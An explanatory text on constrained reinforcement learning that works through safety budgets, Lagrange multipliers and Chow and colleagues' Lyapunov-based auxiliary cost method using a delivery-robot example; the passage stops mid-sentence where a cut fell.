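# Reward and cost shaping for constrained reinforcement learning with safety bounds

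## Safety budgets, baseline policies and stopping times

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second running total, the safety cost, whose expected value must stay under a fixed limit. The limit normally covers a whole episode, such as one delivery trip by a robot, but the agent has to pick its actions one at a time. Much of the theory is therefore about converting the episode limit into a condition the agent can check at each step. One of the main ways to do this is shaping, which means deliberately changing the per-step rewards or costs.

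### A robot with two routes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states x, actions a, a reward r(x,a) for taking action a in state x, and probabilities P(x′|x,a) of moving to each next state x′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|x) to each action in each state.

In this example, a delivery robot starts at a door S and has to reach a charging dock G, where the episode ends. It can follow a corridor, which takes six moves and carries no risk, or cut through a puddle H. Entering the puddle takes one move. Each attempt to leave succeeds with probability 1/2; otherwise the wheels slip and the robot spends another step in the water. Every move earns a reward of −1, so the robot maximises reward by arriving quickly.

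The value function V_π(x) gives the expected total reward from state x onward under policy π. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the total into the present step and everything after it:

V_π(x) = Σ_a π(a|x) [ r(x,a) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) V_π(x′) ], with V_π(G) = 0.

In the puddle, this equation becomes V(H) = −1 + ½V(H), so V(H) = −2. The shortcut therefore has a value of −1 − 2 = −3 from the door, compared with −6 for the corridor. To find the best policy, we replace the average over actions with a maximum. We can do this state by state because a policy that is best from the start is also best from every state it can reach (Bellman's principle of optimality).

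### The constrained problem

Now let each step in state x incur a safety cost d(x) ≥ 0. For the robot, d(H) = 1 and every other state costs nothing. The expected total safety cost from x is

D_π(x) = E[ d(x_0) + d(x_1) + … + d(x_{T−1}) | x_0 = x, π ],

where the stopping time T is the random number of steps until the terminal state. D_π obeys a Bellman equation of its own, with d in place of r. In the puddle, D(H) = 1 + ½D(H), which gives two expected steps in the water. The constrained problem is then

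maximise V_π(x_0) subject to D_π(x_0) ≤ d0,

where d0 is the safety budget. An MDP with such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The standard reference is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a book about a single controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput, that optimises one of them subject to inequality constraints on the others.

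Suppose the budget is d0 = 0.5 and the robot takes the shortcut with probability p. Its expected safety cost is 2p and its expected reward is −6 + 3p. The budget allows p = 1/4 at most, which gives an expected reward of −5.25. A robot that always did the same thing at the door would have to use the corridor, for a reward of −6. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy for a CMDP may therefore have to randomise, unlike the best policy for an ordinary MDP. In problems that limit long-run averages, an optimal policy under L constraints randomises in at most L states, according to the lecture notes *Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

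### Episodes that end and episodes that need not

The stopping time depends on the policy. It is exactly six steps in the corridor and averages three on the shortcut, where it has no upper limit because the wheels could keep slipping. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018), whose proofs the next sections follow, rules out unbounded stopping times by assuming a horizon bound T_max that the stopping time never exceeds under any policy. The paper justifies this assumption by the time-outs that most training set-ups impose, and its experiments use a time-out of 200 steps. For the puddle robot, a time-out that long would change the totals by far less than a rounding error. But T_max can be much larger than the expected stopping time, so substituting one for the other in a rule can greatly change how the rule behaves.

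The alternative is to discount, multiplying a cost incurred at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1, so that the total stays finite even if the episode never ends. The expected discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total for an episode that ends with probability 1 − γ after every step and so lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Altman (1998) therefore treats discounted cost as a special case of total expected cost. Discounted and undiscounted totals can still differ sharply as measures of safety, because discounting gives late accidents less weight. With γ = 0.99, an accident at step 100 counts for only 0.37 of an accident at the start.

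### Why a whole-episode budget resists one-step checks

A budget set at the start can break Bellman's principle. In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) analyse an example from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). The example limits the long-run share of time in bad states to 12.5%, whereas the robot's limit is on an episode total, but the arithmetic is similar. With probability 1/2 the process enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it arrives at y, the only state with a choice of action. Action b leads to a region that pays $20 a step and has 10% bad time, and action a leads to one that pays $10 a step and has less bad time. Choosing b gives an average of ½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit, so only a is allowed. If the process had started at y, b would also be allowed, because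 10% is under the limit.

The right action at y depends on how much of the budget goes to a branch that the process did not take. Chong and colleagues keep a version of Bellman's principle by changing the limit at y to the budget left over from the other branch, here 5%. Under that tighter limit, a is again the best choice at y. They concede that this would probably not have satisfied Haviv. Once the process is at y, the other branch can no longer happen, so it seems odd that it should still rule out an action.

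The difficulty would go away if every episode had to stay within its budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the agent could then track its remaining budget as an extra variable and compare each step's cost with it. This check doesn't work for a limit on the expected total, because single episodes may exceed the budget as long as the average doesn't. The best policy for the puddle robot stays dry on three trips in four, and on the rest it spends an average of two steps in the water. That averages half a step per trip, which is exactly the budget, even though every trip that enters the water exceeds it.

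One could also split the budget equally among the steps. Chow and colleagues describe a step-wise surrogate that requires the expected safety cost of the next step to be at most d0/T_max in every state. Any policy that meets this constraint is safe, because an episode has at most T_max steps and its total expected cost therefore cannot exceed d0. With a time-out of 200 steps, though, the puddle robot's limit is 0.0025 per step, while a robot already in the puddle faces an expected next cost of 1/2. The constraint therefore allows only the corridor and prevents the robot from using any of its budget.

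Chow and colleagues' own method starts instead from a baseline policy π_B that is already known to meet the budget. If no better baseline is available, a policy that minimises safety cost and ignores reward is enough. Suppose the robot's baseline takes the shortcut on one trip in ten. Then D_πB(S) = 0.2, and the slack, the unused part of the budget, is d0 − D_πB(S) = 0.3. The baseline has an expected return of −5.7 and an expected stopping time of 5.7 steps. Using the slack can give a better policy, and the problem becomes how to divide 0.3 among the steps of an episode of random length.

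### The probability of ever entering a hazard

Engineers often want to limit the probability that a system ever enters a hazardous region, which is a reachability constraint. A second visit adds nothing to this probability, so it does not look like a sum of per-step costs. Chow and colleagues express it as one by adding a binary variable s to the state. The variable starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 after the agent's first visit to a hazard. The safety cost at each step is s times the indicator of being in a hazard. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if the agent ever enters a hazard and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is the probability of entry, and the budget d0 is the highest probability allowed. Adding s at most doubles the number of states.

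Without the memory, a budget on expected visits still limits the probability of any visit. Every episode with a visit has at least one, so the expected number of visits is at least the probability of visiting at all. Wachi and colleagues prove the same thing with Boole's inequality (the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities). The bound can be loose. A budget of 0.5 expected visits limits the puddle robot to p = 1/4, and so to a 25% chance of getting wet. With the memory, a budget of 0.5 limits the probability itself, so p can rise to 1/2 and the expected reward improves from −5.25 to −4.5.

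The argument holds only if costs are undiscounted. With γ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to enter a hazard for the first and only time at step 100 has a discounted cost of 0.37, so it would meet a budget of 0.5.

### The Lagrange multiplier method

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on safety cost and adjust the price until the budget holds. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, and the combined objective is

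V_π(x_0) − λ (D_π(x_0) − d0).

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r(x,a) − λd(x), and any standard algorithm applies. The learner alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ ← max(0, λ + η(D_π(x_0) − d0)), where η is a step size. The update raises λ when D_π(x_0) exceeds the budget d0 and lowers it toward zero when D_π(x_0) is below the budget.

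The puddle robot can repeatedly exceed its safety budget while the price adjusts. At price λ the shortcut is worth −3 − 2λ and the corridor −6, so the robot's preference changes at λ = 1.5. Suppose λ starts at 0, η = 0.4, and the robot adopts the best policy at each price. It takes the shortcut at prices 0, 0.6 and 1.2, each time with an expected safety cost of 2, four times the budget. At 1.8 it switches to the corridor, which has no safety cost, so the price falls to 1.4 and the robot returns to the shortcut. It then repeats a cycle of one shortcut policy and three corridor policies forever. The average over the cycle meets the budget exactly and matches the ideal 1-in-4 mixture, but no single policy in the sequence is that mixture. Even knowing the correct price would not be enough to find it, because at λ = 1.5 the two routes tie, as do all mixtures of them, including those that break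 the budget.

Real learners change their policies more gradually, yet they show the same pattern. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) attribute it to the update rule. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it lags behind the current cost, overshoots and oscillates. The convergence proofs they cite require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies can violate the constraint before the multiplier takes full effect. To correct this, they add terms that respond to the current violation and its rate of change.

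Later papers still report the problem despite that remedy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, trained simulated vehicles with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm. With the classical multiplier, cost exceeded the budget for 68% of training on one task and 81% on another. Their own controller reduced this to 42% and 47%. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the classical rule with Stooke and colleagues' more responsive rule on eight tasks and found neither consistently better. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the final average cost was 9.1 with the classical rule and 27.5 with the more responsive one, at the settings they used for it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise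 Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instability as a recognised difficulty even with a single multiplier.

In a simulator, a policy that violates the constraint during training wastes only computing time, but a physical robot has to run its intermediate policies to collect data, so their violations happen in the real world. For that reason, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) describes the Lagrangian method as potentially unsuitable where safety during training is crucial. Proofs of safety during training are scarce for expected-total budgets. Only one of the methods that learn by interaction in Wachi and colleagues' table for this formulation has such a guarantee.

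### Three meanings of shaping

Researchers use the word "shaping" for three operations that have quite different effects on the problem.

Chow and colleagues use the term "cost-shaping" for adding an auxiliary cost ε(x) to the safety cost d(x) and computing the expected total of both under the baseline policy. This total is a Lyapunov function L. It is an upper bound on a new policy's future safety cost if, in every state, the current safety cost plus the expected value of L at the next state under that policy is no more than L at the current state. The auxiliary cost leaves the agent's rewards and true safety costs unchanged and only determines how far a new policy may depart from the baseline.

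Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward or cost of each step, where Φ is a function of the state. In an undiscounted episode, the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is zero at the dock, the value of every route from the door changes by −Φ(S), so the shortcut remains three points better than the corridor. The ranking of policies does not change, but the different signals at each step may help the learner learn faster.

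A penalty, by contrast, is meant to change the best policy. It is a negative reward for unsafe states that replaces or supplements the budget, and with a fixed size w per step it acts like a fixed Lagrange multiplier. For the puddle robot, the shortcut is the best policy for any w below 1.5 and the corridor is the best for any w above 1.5, so no penalty makes the 1-in-4 mixture the only best policy. A workable size is harder to find when there are more requirements. Roy and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and almost never running out of energy, and tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, every size produced an agent that met it, and many of these agents also navigated well. With lava added, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements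 and navigated well, and with all three requirements none of the 343 did. Penalties can also affect the stopping time, since an agent that loses reward at every step may learn to end the episode as soon as it can.

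## How an auxiliary per-step cost proves a new policy safe

Chow and colleagues use a Lyapunov function to replace the budget for a whole episode with one inequality for each state. A new policy that satisfies the inequality in every state has an expected safety cost of at most d0, and we can establish this before the robot runs it.

### Lyapunov functions designed by hand

Lyapunov functions come from control engineering, where engineers usually use them to prove that a system settles at a target. A pendulum with friction loses energy as it swings, so we know it must eventually hang still without calculating its path. A Lyapunov function takes the place of energy in systems that have no obvious energy. It is positive everywhere except at the target and never rises while the controller runs.

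Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, combined Lyapunov-based control with reinforcement learning for problems where a system must reach a target at the lowest cost. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent a fixed set of controllers designed with Lyapunov methods and let it learn when to switch between them. The design made every switching policy safe, so the agent could experiment freely within the set. Kushwaha and Biron (2025, updated 2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, describe several later approaches, including one in which Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) learned a model of the system from data and used a Lyapunov function to identify a region of states from which the controller returns the system to its target.

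Chow and colleagues criticized this earlier work because designers had to invent the Lyapunov function by hand, with no general method, and because nobody had used one to express the cost limit of a CMDP.

An older method, which Chow and colleagues trace to Gábor and Kalmár's *Multi-criteria reinforcement learning* (1998), handled the cost limit, but very cautiously. It calculates an upper bound on safety cost by counting every possible action as costing at least d0, even if its true cost is zero. For the puddle robot with d0 = 0.5, the corridor counts as 0.5 and the puddle as 2. Any chance of taking the shortcut pushes the average above 0.5, so the method permits only the corridor.

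### The condition and the proof

Take a function L that assigns a non-negative number to each state, and a policy π that we want to check. The Lyapunov condition has three parts:

d(x) + Σ_a π(a|x) Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) L(x′) ≤ L(x) in every non-terminal state x,

L(x) = 0 at the terminal state,

L(x_0) ≤ d0.

We can think of L(x) as the agent's safety budget in state x. The expected budget at the next state must be at most L(x) − d(x), where d(x) is the current cost.

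Suppose L(S) = 0.5 at the door, L(H) = 2 in the puddle, and L = 0 in the corridor and at the dock. The robot takes the shortcut with probability ¼. At the door, the immediate cost is 0 and the expected value of L at the next state is ¼ × 2 = 0.5, so their sum equals L(S). In the puddle, the immediate cost is 1 and the expected value of L at the next state is ½ × 2 = 1, so their sum equals L(H). In the corridor, both sides are zero. The policy therefore satisfies the condition in every state, and L(S) equals the budget.

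To prove that passing everywhere is enough, start with the inequality at x_0:

d(x_0) + E[L(x_1)] ≤ L(x_0).

The same inequality holds at x_1, whichever state that turns out to be, so E[L(x_1)] is at least E[d(x_1)] + E[L(x_2)]. Substituting this gives

d(x_0) + E[d(x_1)] + E[L(x_2)] ≤ L(x_0).

Each further substitution brings in the cost of one more step. After n steps we have

E[d(x_0) + … + d(x_{n−1})] + E[L(x_n)] ≤ L(x_0),

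where an episode that has already ended contributes nothing more. By step T_max every episode has ended, so the term with L is zero and the sum of costs is D_π(x_0). Hence D_π(x_0) ≤ L(x_0) ≤ d0.

The proof also works without a horizon bound. Since L is never negative, we can drop E[L(x_n)] for any n, which leaves an expected total cost of at most L(x_0) over the first n steps. This holds for every n, so it holds for the whole episode, however long it lasts. For a discounted total, we multiply the expected next L by γ and make the same substitutions. Chow and colleagues present the argument more compactly, as repeated application of the Bellman equation, while Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, write it out as an induction over steps.

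The sum can start in any state, so a policy that passes satisfies D_π(x) ≤ L(x) everywhere. Mhamed and Gu also show that, for such a policy, the probability of being in state x at any given step is at most d0/L(x), so the agent can rarely be in a state where L is large. With L(H) = 2 and d0 = 0.5, the robot has at most a 25% chance of being in the puddle at any given step. The 1-in-4 policy reaches that limit on its first move.

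The condition constrains only the average of L, so it is weaker than its counterpart in control engineering. On one trip in four, the robot steps into the puddle and L rises from 0.5 to 2. On the other three, L falls to zero, so the average stays at 0.5 and the policy passes. Kushwaha and Biron stress that a limit on expected cost does not keep every trajectory out of the unsafe states.

### Why the baseline's own cost leaves little room

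The proof works for any L that meets the condition, but for many choices of L no policy can meet it. A policy that meets the condition has D_π(x) ≤ L(x), so L(x) must be at least the smallest safety cost that any policy can achieve from x. If we set L(H) = 1, for instance, the robot incurs a safety cost of 1 in the puddle, and the expected value of L at the next step is ½. The sum exceeds L(H), so the policy fails the condition whatever the robot does at the door.

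Setting L = D_πB, the baseline's expected cost, avoids this problem. By the Bellman equation, D_πB(x) equals d(x) plus the expected value of D_πB at the next state under the baseline, so the baseline satisfies the condition with equality in every state. D_πB is zero at the terminal state, and D_πB(x_0) ≤ d0 because the baseline meets the budget.

But any new policy that passes with this L must have an expected cost no higher than the baseline's in every state, D_π(x) ≤ D_πB(x), so it can't use any of the slack. The puddle robot's baseline takes the shortcut on one trip in ten, which gives L(S) = 0.2. At the door the condition becomes 2p ≤ 0.2, so p can't exceed 0.1. A baseline that minimises safety cost is even more restrictive, because only actions that tie for the lowest cost can pass. If the robot's baseline always takes the corridor, L(S) is zero and the robot can never take the shortcut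 through the puddle.

To allow more policies, Mhamed and Gu propose a looser test for deterministic environments. They keep L = D_πB but accept any policy for which d(x) plus the expected value of D_πB at the next state is at most the larger of d0 and D_πB(x). They show that an optimal policy passes this test under an assumption taken from Chow and colleagues.

Unsafe policies can also pass it. Imagine ten rooms in a row, each with a safety cost of 1 and a side exit that ends the episode. The baseline takes the exit in whichever room it starts, so D_πB = 1 in every room. Let d0 = 2. Continuing to the next room incurs a cost of 1 now and 1 later if the baseline then takes over, which is within the limit of 2 in every room. A policy that always continues therefore passes every check but incurs a total cost of 10. The original condition rules this out because its right-hand side is L(x), which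 does not reset to the full budget after each step.

### Adding an auxiliary cost to create a margin

Chow and colleagues make room by charging the baseline an auxiliary cost ε(x) ≥ 0 in addition to the safety cost when they calculate L:

L(x) = E[ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} (d(x_t) + ε(x_t)) | x_0 = x, π_B ].

This equals D_πB(x) plus the baseline's expected total of ε from x. To keep L(x_0) ≤ d0, the expected total of ε from x_0 must not exceed the slack.

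The Bellman equation for L is

L(x) = d(x) + ε(x) + Σ_a π_B(a|x) Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) L(x′).

Moving ε(x) to the left side shows that the baseline's current safety cost plus its expected next L equals L(x) − ε(x). The baseline therefore satisfies the Lyapunov condition in state x with a margin of ε(x), which a new policy can use.

To find out how much the policy can change, define the state-action Lyapunov function

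Q_L(x,a) = d(x) + ε(x) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) L(x′).

This is the expected total of safety and auxiliary costs if the agent takes action a in state x and follows the baseline from then on. Averaging Q_L over the baseline's actions gives L(x). Averaging it over the new policy's actions gives the left side of the Lyapunov condition plus ε(x). We can therefore rewrite the condition as

Σ_a π(a|x) Q_L(x,a) − ε(x) ≤ Σ_a π_B(a|x) Q_L(x,a),

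or, after rearranging,

Σ_a [π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] Q_L(x,a) ≤ ε(x).

Chow and colleagues write this as (π − π_B)·Q_L ≤ ε(x). The left side is the expected increase in cost if the agent follows π for one step and then returns to the baseline. Once L is fixed, the constraint is linear in the new action probabilities and involves only those at x, so we can choose the policy one state at a time. If both policies are deterministic, the new action's Q_L may exceed the baseline action's by at most ε(x), which is the form *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) uses.

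In the puddle robot example, the auxiliary cost is 0.3 at the door and zero everywhere else. The robot is at the door exactly once per trip, so this uses up the slack of 0.3. L(S) rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and L(H) stays at 2. The shortcut has Q_L = 0.3 + 2 = 2.3, and the corridor has Q_L = 0.3. The constraint at the door is (p − 0.1) × (2.3 − 0.3) ≤ 0.3, so p can be as high as 0.25, which gives the best policy within the budget.

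The constraint depends only on differences in Q_L between actions, so d(x) and ε(x) cancel and only the expected next L matters. When ε is the same in every state, Sikchi and colleagues use this to simplify the calculation by replacing Q_L with the baseline's expected safety cost after each action, without the auxiliary cost. This is exact in their setting, where costs are discounted and episodes never end, because a constant ε then adds the same amount, ε/(1 − γ), to L in every state. In an undiscounted episode, L includes ε times the expected number of remaining steps, which can depend on the action. After its first move the robot has five steps left in the corridor but an average of two in the puddle, so the auxiliary cost does not cancel.

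### The auxiliary cost that reproduces the optimal policy's cost

Placing 0.3 at the door worked because we already knew the best policy. Lemma 1 of Chow and colleagues generalises this to any optimal policy π* of the CMDP. For some ε, L equals D_π*, the expected safety cost of π*. The optimal policy then satisfies the Lyapunov condition with equality in every state, so a search over the policies that satisfy the condition can find it.

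The idea of the proof is to insert D_π* into the Bellman equation for L and solve for ε. We need

D_π*(x) = d(x) + ε(x) + Σ_a π_B(a|x) Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) D_π*(x′).

But D_π* also satisfies its own Bellman equation, which has π* in place of π_B and no ε. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

ε(x) = Σ_a [π*(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) D_π*(x′).

The Bellman equation for the baseline has only one solution when episodes end, so the L built with this ε must equal D_π*. The auxiliary cost at x is the extra future safety cost from choosing an action with π* instead of π_B, if the agent follows π* afterwards in either case.

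The appendix of Chow and colleagues' paper prints this formula with the wrong sign, using π_B − π* instead of π* − π_B. In the robot example, the version above gives (0.25 − 0.1) × 2 = 0.3 at the door, so L(S) = 0.5, which is the optimal policy's cost. The printed version gives −0.3, so L(S) = −0.1, but an expected total of non-negative costs can't be negative.

The lemma also limits the size of ε. The limit depends on how far apart the two policies are, measured by the total variation distance

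D_TV(π*‖π_B)(x) = ½ Σ_a |π*(a|x) − π_B(a|x)|.

This distance is the amount of probability that we would have to move between actions to turn one policy into the other. It is 0 if they choose identically in state x and 1 if they never choose the same action. At the robot's door it is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. An episode has at most T_max steps, each costing at most D_max, so D_π* is never more than T_max × D_max. The absolute differences between the action probabilities sum to 2D_TV. Multiplying the two gives

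|ε(x)| ≤ 2 T_max D_max D_TV(π*‖π_B)(x).

The sign error doesn't affect this bound, because the bound uses only the absolute value, but the bound can be very loose. With a time-out of 200 steps, it is 2 × 200 × 1 × 0.15 = 60 at the robot's door, 200 times the true value of 0.3. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because the probability differences sum to zero and D_π* is non-negative. Most of the looseness comes from using T_max, since the robot's future safety cost is never more than 2, however long the time-out.

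We cannot calculate ε from Lemma 1 in practice, because the formula contains the policy we are trying to find. The exact ε can also be negative. Suppose the corridor has a shallow puddle that costs 1 and saves no time, and the baseline walks through it on one pass in ten. The optimal policy never does, so the formula gives ε = −0.1 at the state just before the puddle. With L = D_π*, the baseline would fail the Lyapunov condition there. D_π* is a Lyapunov function for the baseline only where ε is non-negative, although Chow and colleagues describe it as one in general. Any policy that met the condition with this L would still be safe, but the baseline might not be among the candidates, and the proof that each new policy earns at least as much reward requires that it is. The algorithms therefore use a non-negative ε that they can calculate from the baseline alone.

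### Safe policy iteration

Ordinary policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. Safe policy iteration adds a Lyapunov constraint to the improvement step. It starts from a policy π_0 that meets the budget, and round k goes as follows.

1. Calculate D_πk, the expected safety cost of the current policy, and the slack d0 − D_πk(x_0).
2. Choose an auxiliary cost ε_k ≥ 0 whose expected total under π_k is no more than the slack, and calculate L_k and Q_L from it. Chow and colleagues choose the ε_k with the largest sum over all states, because a larger ε leaves more policies to choose from.
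3. Calculate V_πk, the expected reward of the current policy.
4. In each state, choose the action probabilities π_{k+1}(·|x) that maximise Σ_a π(a|x) [r(x,a) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) V_πk(x′)], subject to (π − π_k)·Q_L ≤ ε_k(x).
5. Make π_{k+1} the new baseline and start the next round.

In step 4, each state has a small linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Apart from the constraints that make π a probability distribution, the program has only one inequality, so there is an optimal solution that uses at most two actions. The robot's mixture of corridor and shortcut is an example.

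If the model is known and the number of states is manageable, we could instead solve the whole CMDP exactly as one large linear program, whose variables are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. But Chow and colleagues put the computing time at the cube of the number of states times the cube of the number of actions, and they see no clear way to extend the program to problems where the agent has to learn the model. In contrast, safe policy iteration is built from value functions, which standard reinforcement learning methods already estimate.

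**Each new policy stays within the budget.** Suppose π_k meets the budget. The slack is then non-negative, so a suitable ε_k exists, such as zero. By construction, L_k is non-negative, is zero at the terminal state, and satisfies L_k(x_0) ≤ d0. Step 4 can always choose π_k itself, because π_k makes the left side of the constraint zero. The policy that step 4 selects satisfies the Lyapunov condition in every state, so the summation proof gives D_πk+1(x_0) ≤ L_k(x_0) ≤ d0. Since π_0 meets the budget, all later policies do too.

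**Each new policy earns at least as much reward.** Step 4 maximises over a set that includes π_k, and π_k itself scores V_πk(x). The new policy must therefore score at least that in every state:

V_πk(x) ≤ Σ_a π_{k+1}(a|x) [r(x,a) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) V_πk(x′)].

This inequality has the same form as the Lyapunov condition, with the direction reversed. We apply it again to V_{π_k}(x′), then to the value of each later state until the episode ends, where V is zero. The right side becomes the expected total reward of π_{k+1}, so V_{π_k}(x) ≤ V_{π_{k+1}}(x) in every state.

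The puddle robot needs one round with the auxiliary cost of 0.3 at the door. The shortcut has the higher reward, so step 4 raises p from 0.1 to 0.25, the most the constraint allows. This improves the expected reward from −5.7 to −5.25. In the next round the slack is zero, so the policy stays the same.

Both proofs assume that we know the transition probabilities and calculate every expectation exactly. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* extends the method to neural networks with the same qualification, claiming safety throughout training only if approximation errors are ignored.

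### Safe value iteration

Evaluating V_πk completely in every round can be slow. Safe value iteration keeps a running estimate Q_k(x,a) of the reward from taking action a in state x and behaving well afterwards, and updates it by one step per round:

Q_{k+1}(x,a) = r(x,a) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) max_π Σ_a′ π(a′|x′) Q_k(x′,a′).

The maximum covers only action probabilities that satisfy the current Lyapunov constraint at x′. The algorithm then takes the best permitted policy under the current estimate as its new baseline and recalculates D, ε and L.

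The safety proof carries over unchanged because it relies only on the Lyapunov constraint. An inaccurate reward estimate Q_k can therefore lower the policy's reward but cannot make the policy unsafe. The expected safety cost of each baseline must still be known exactly. Chow and colleagues do not prove for this algorithm that each policy earns at least as much reward as the one before. The earlier argument requires the true value of the current policy, and Q_k may not be the value of any policy.

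### Where the iteration can stop short of the optimum

Neither algorithm has a general proof that it reaches the best policy within the budget. In safe policy iteration, the expected rewards converge because they never fall and cannot exceed the unconstrained optimum. To show that the policies also converge, Chow and colleagues add small terms to steps 2 and 4 that make each solution unique. They prove that an optimal policy is among the candidates, but only by assuming that the baseline is already close enough to it.

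The guarantee of no loss in reward can keep the algorithm from reaching the optimum. Suppose the robot's route has two puddles in a row. Crossing either one takes an expected 2 steps in the water, but crossing the first saves three moves on average and crossing the second saves only one. The budget is again 0.5. The baseline avoids the first puddle and crosses the second on one trip in four, which uses the whole budget and saves an average of a quarter of a move per trip. The best policy would cross the first puddle on one trip in four and avoid the second, saving an average of three quarters of a move per trip.

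Safe policy iteration never finds this policy. There is no slack, so ε is zero in every state that the baseline visits, and the constraint rules out any use of the first puddle. To free some of the budget, the robot would have to use the second puddle less. That would lower the expected reward from that point on, which step 4 doesn't allow in any state. The algorithm therefore returns the baseline unchanged in every round. No other auxiliary cost would help, because there is no slack to distribute.

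Even when there is slack, the policy may not improve if the auxiliary cost is put in the wrong state. In the single-puddle example, the baseline takes the shortcut on one trip in ten. The largest-sum rule in step 2 puts all of the auxiliary cost in the state that the baseline visits least, since each unit there uses up the least slack. That state is the puddle, which the baseline visits an expected 0.2 times per trip, so ε(H) = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and L(H) rises from 2 to 5. At the door, where ε is zero, the constraint is (p − 0.1) × 5 ≤ 0, and p stays at 0.1 forever. The margin of 1.5 in the puddle doesn't help, because the robot chooses its route only at the door. Chow and colleagues also offer a constant auxiliary cost, equal to the slack divided by the baseline's expected stopping time, which gives the robot some margin in every state, including the door.

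## Setting the auxiliary cost from the expected time to termination

The simplest way to spread the slack over an episode is to charge the same auxiliary cost ε in every state. The baseline then pays ε at each step, so its expected total is ε × E[T], where E[T] is its expected stopping time from the start state. This gives

L(x_0) = D_πB(x_0) + ε E[T],

which must not exceed d0. The largest constant that fits is

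ε = (d0 − D_πB(x_0)) / E[T],

or the slack divided by the baseline's expected number of steps. Chow and colleagues use this constant in their learning algorithms.

The puddle robot's baseline has a slack of 0.3 and an expected stopping time of 5.7 steps, so ε = 0.3/5.7 = 0.053. In the puddle the robot has two expected steps left, each costing 1 + ε, which gives L(H) = 2.105. After its first move along the corridor it has five free steps left, which gives L = 5ε = 0.263. The check at the door is then

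(p − 0.1) × (2.105 − 0.263) ≤ 0.053,

and p can rise from 0.1 to 0.129. Putting all the slack at the door allowed 0.25 straight away, but the constant leaves most of the slack available for later rounds. With p = 0.129 as the new baseline, the slack is 0.243, and the next round distributes that. Each round closes 4/21 of the remaining gap to 0.25, so p passes 0.2 in the sixth round and 0.24 in the thirteenth.

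### Dividing by a time-out or using a discount factor

If we know the transition probabilities, E[T] is no harder to calculate than D_πB, because it is the expected total of a cost of 1 per step. Where the calculation is too expensive, Chow and colleagues suggest dividing by the horizon bound instead:

ε = (d0 − D_πB(x_0)) / T_max.

Setting the auxiliary cost from T_max instead of E[T] is safe because E[T] never exceeds T_max, so the auxiliary costs cannot add up to more than the slack. They may add up to far less. With a time-out of 200 steps, the puddle robot has ε = 0.0015 and L(S) = 0.2086, so the auxiliary costs use less than 3% of the slack. The first round raises p only to 0.1008, an increase 38 times smaller than with the expected stopping time.

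For discounted costs, the charge at step t counts as γ^t ε. If the episode never ends, these charges add up to ε/(1 − γ), and the largest constant is

ε = (1 − γ) (d0 − D_πB(x_0)).

This version divides the slack by 1/(1 − γ) instead of the expected stopping time. Sikchi and colleagues derive it in full, and *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* also uses it.

Many discounted problems have episodes that end. The formula is still safe for them, but it can make ε much too small. With γ = 0.99, it divides the slack by 100, while the puddle robot's baseline takes only about 5.6 discounted steps. Dividing by the expected discounted number of steps, E[1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)], would make the robot's ε about 18 times larger and still respect the discounted budget.

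Mixing discounted and undiscounted totals can break the guarantee. Suppose the budget limits the undiscounted total, but a programmer sets ε to (1 − γ) times the slack with γ = 0.99. If the baseline's episodes last 300 steps on average, the auxiliary costs add up to three times the slack, and L(x_0) exceeds the budget. *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh, 2021), which adds uncertainty estimates and a memory to Chow and colleagues' method, mixes the two. It defines L as a discounted total but the budget and ε through undiscounted ones, although the proof needs the same convention throughout.

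### Learning the expected stopping time

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to estimate D_πB and E[T] from experience. Chow and colleagues train two neural networks for this. The cost critic Q_D(x,a) estimates the total safety cost if the agent takes action a in state x and then follows the baseline. The stopping-time critic Q_T(x,a) estimates the number of steps until the episode ends, under the same assumption. The exact values satisfy

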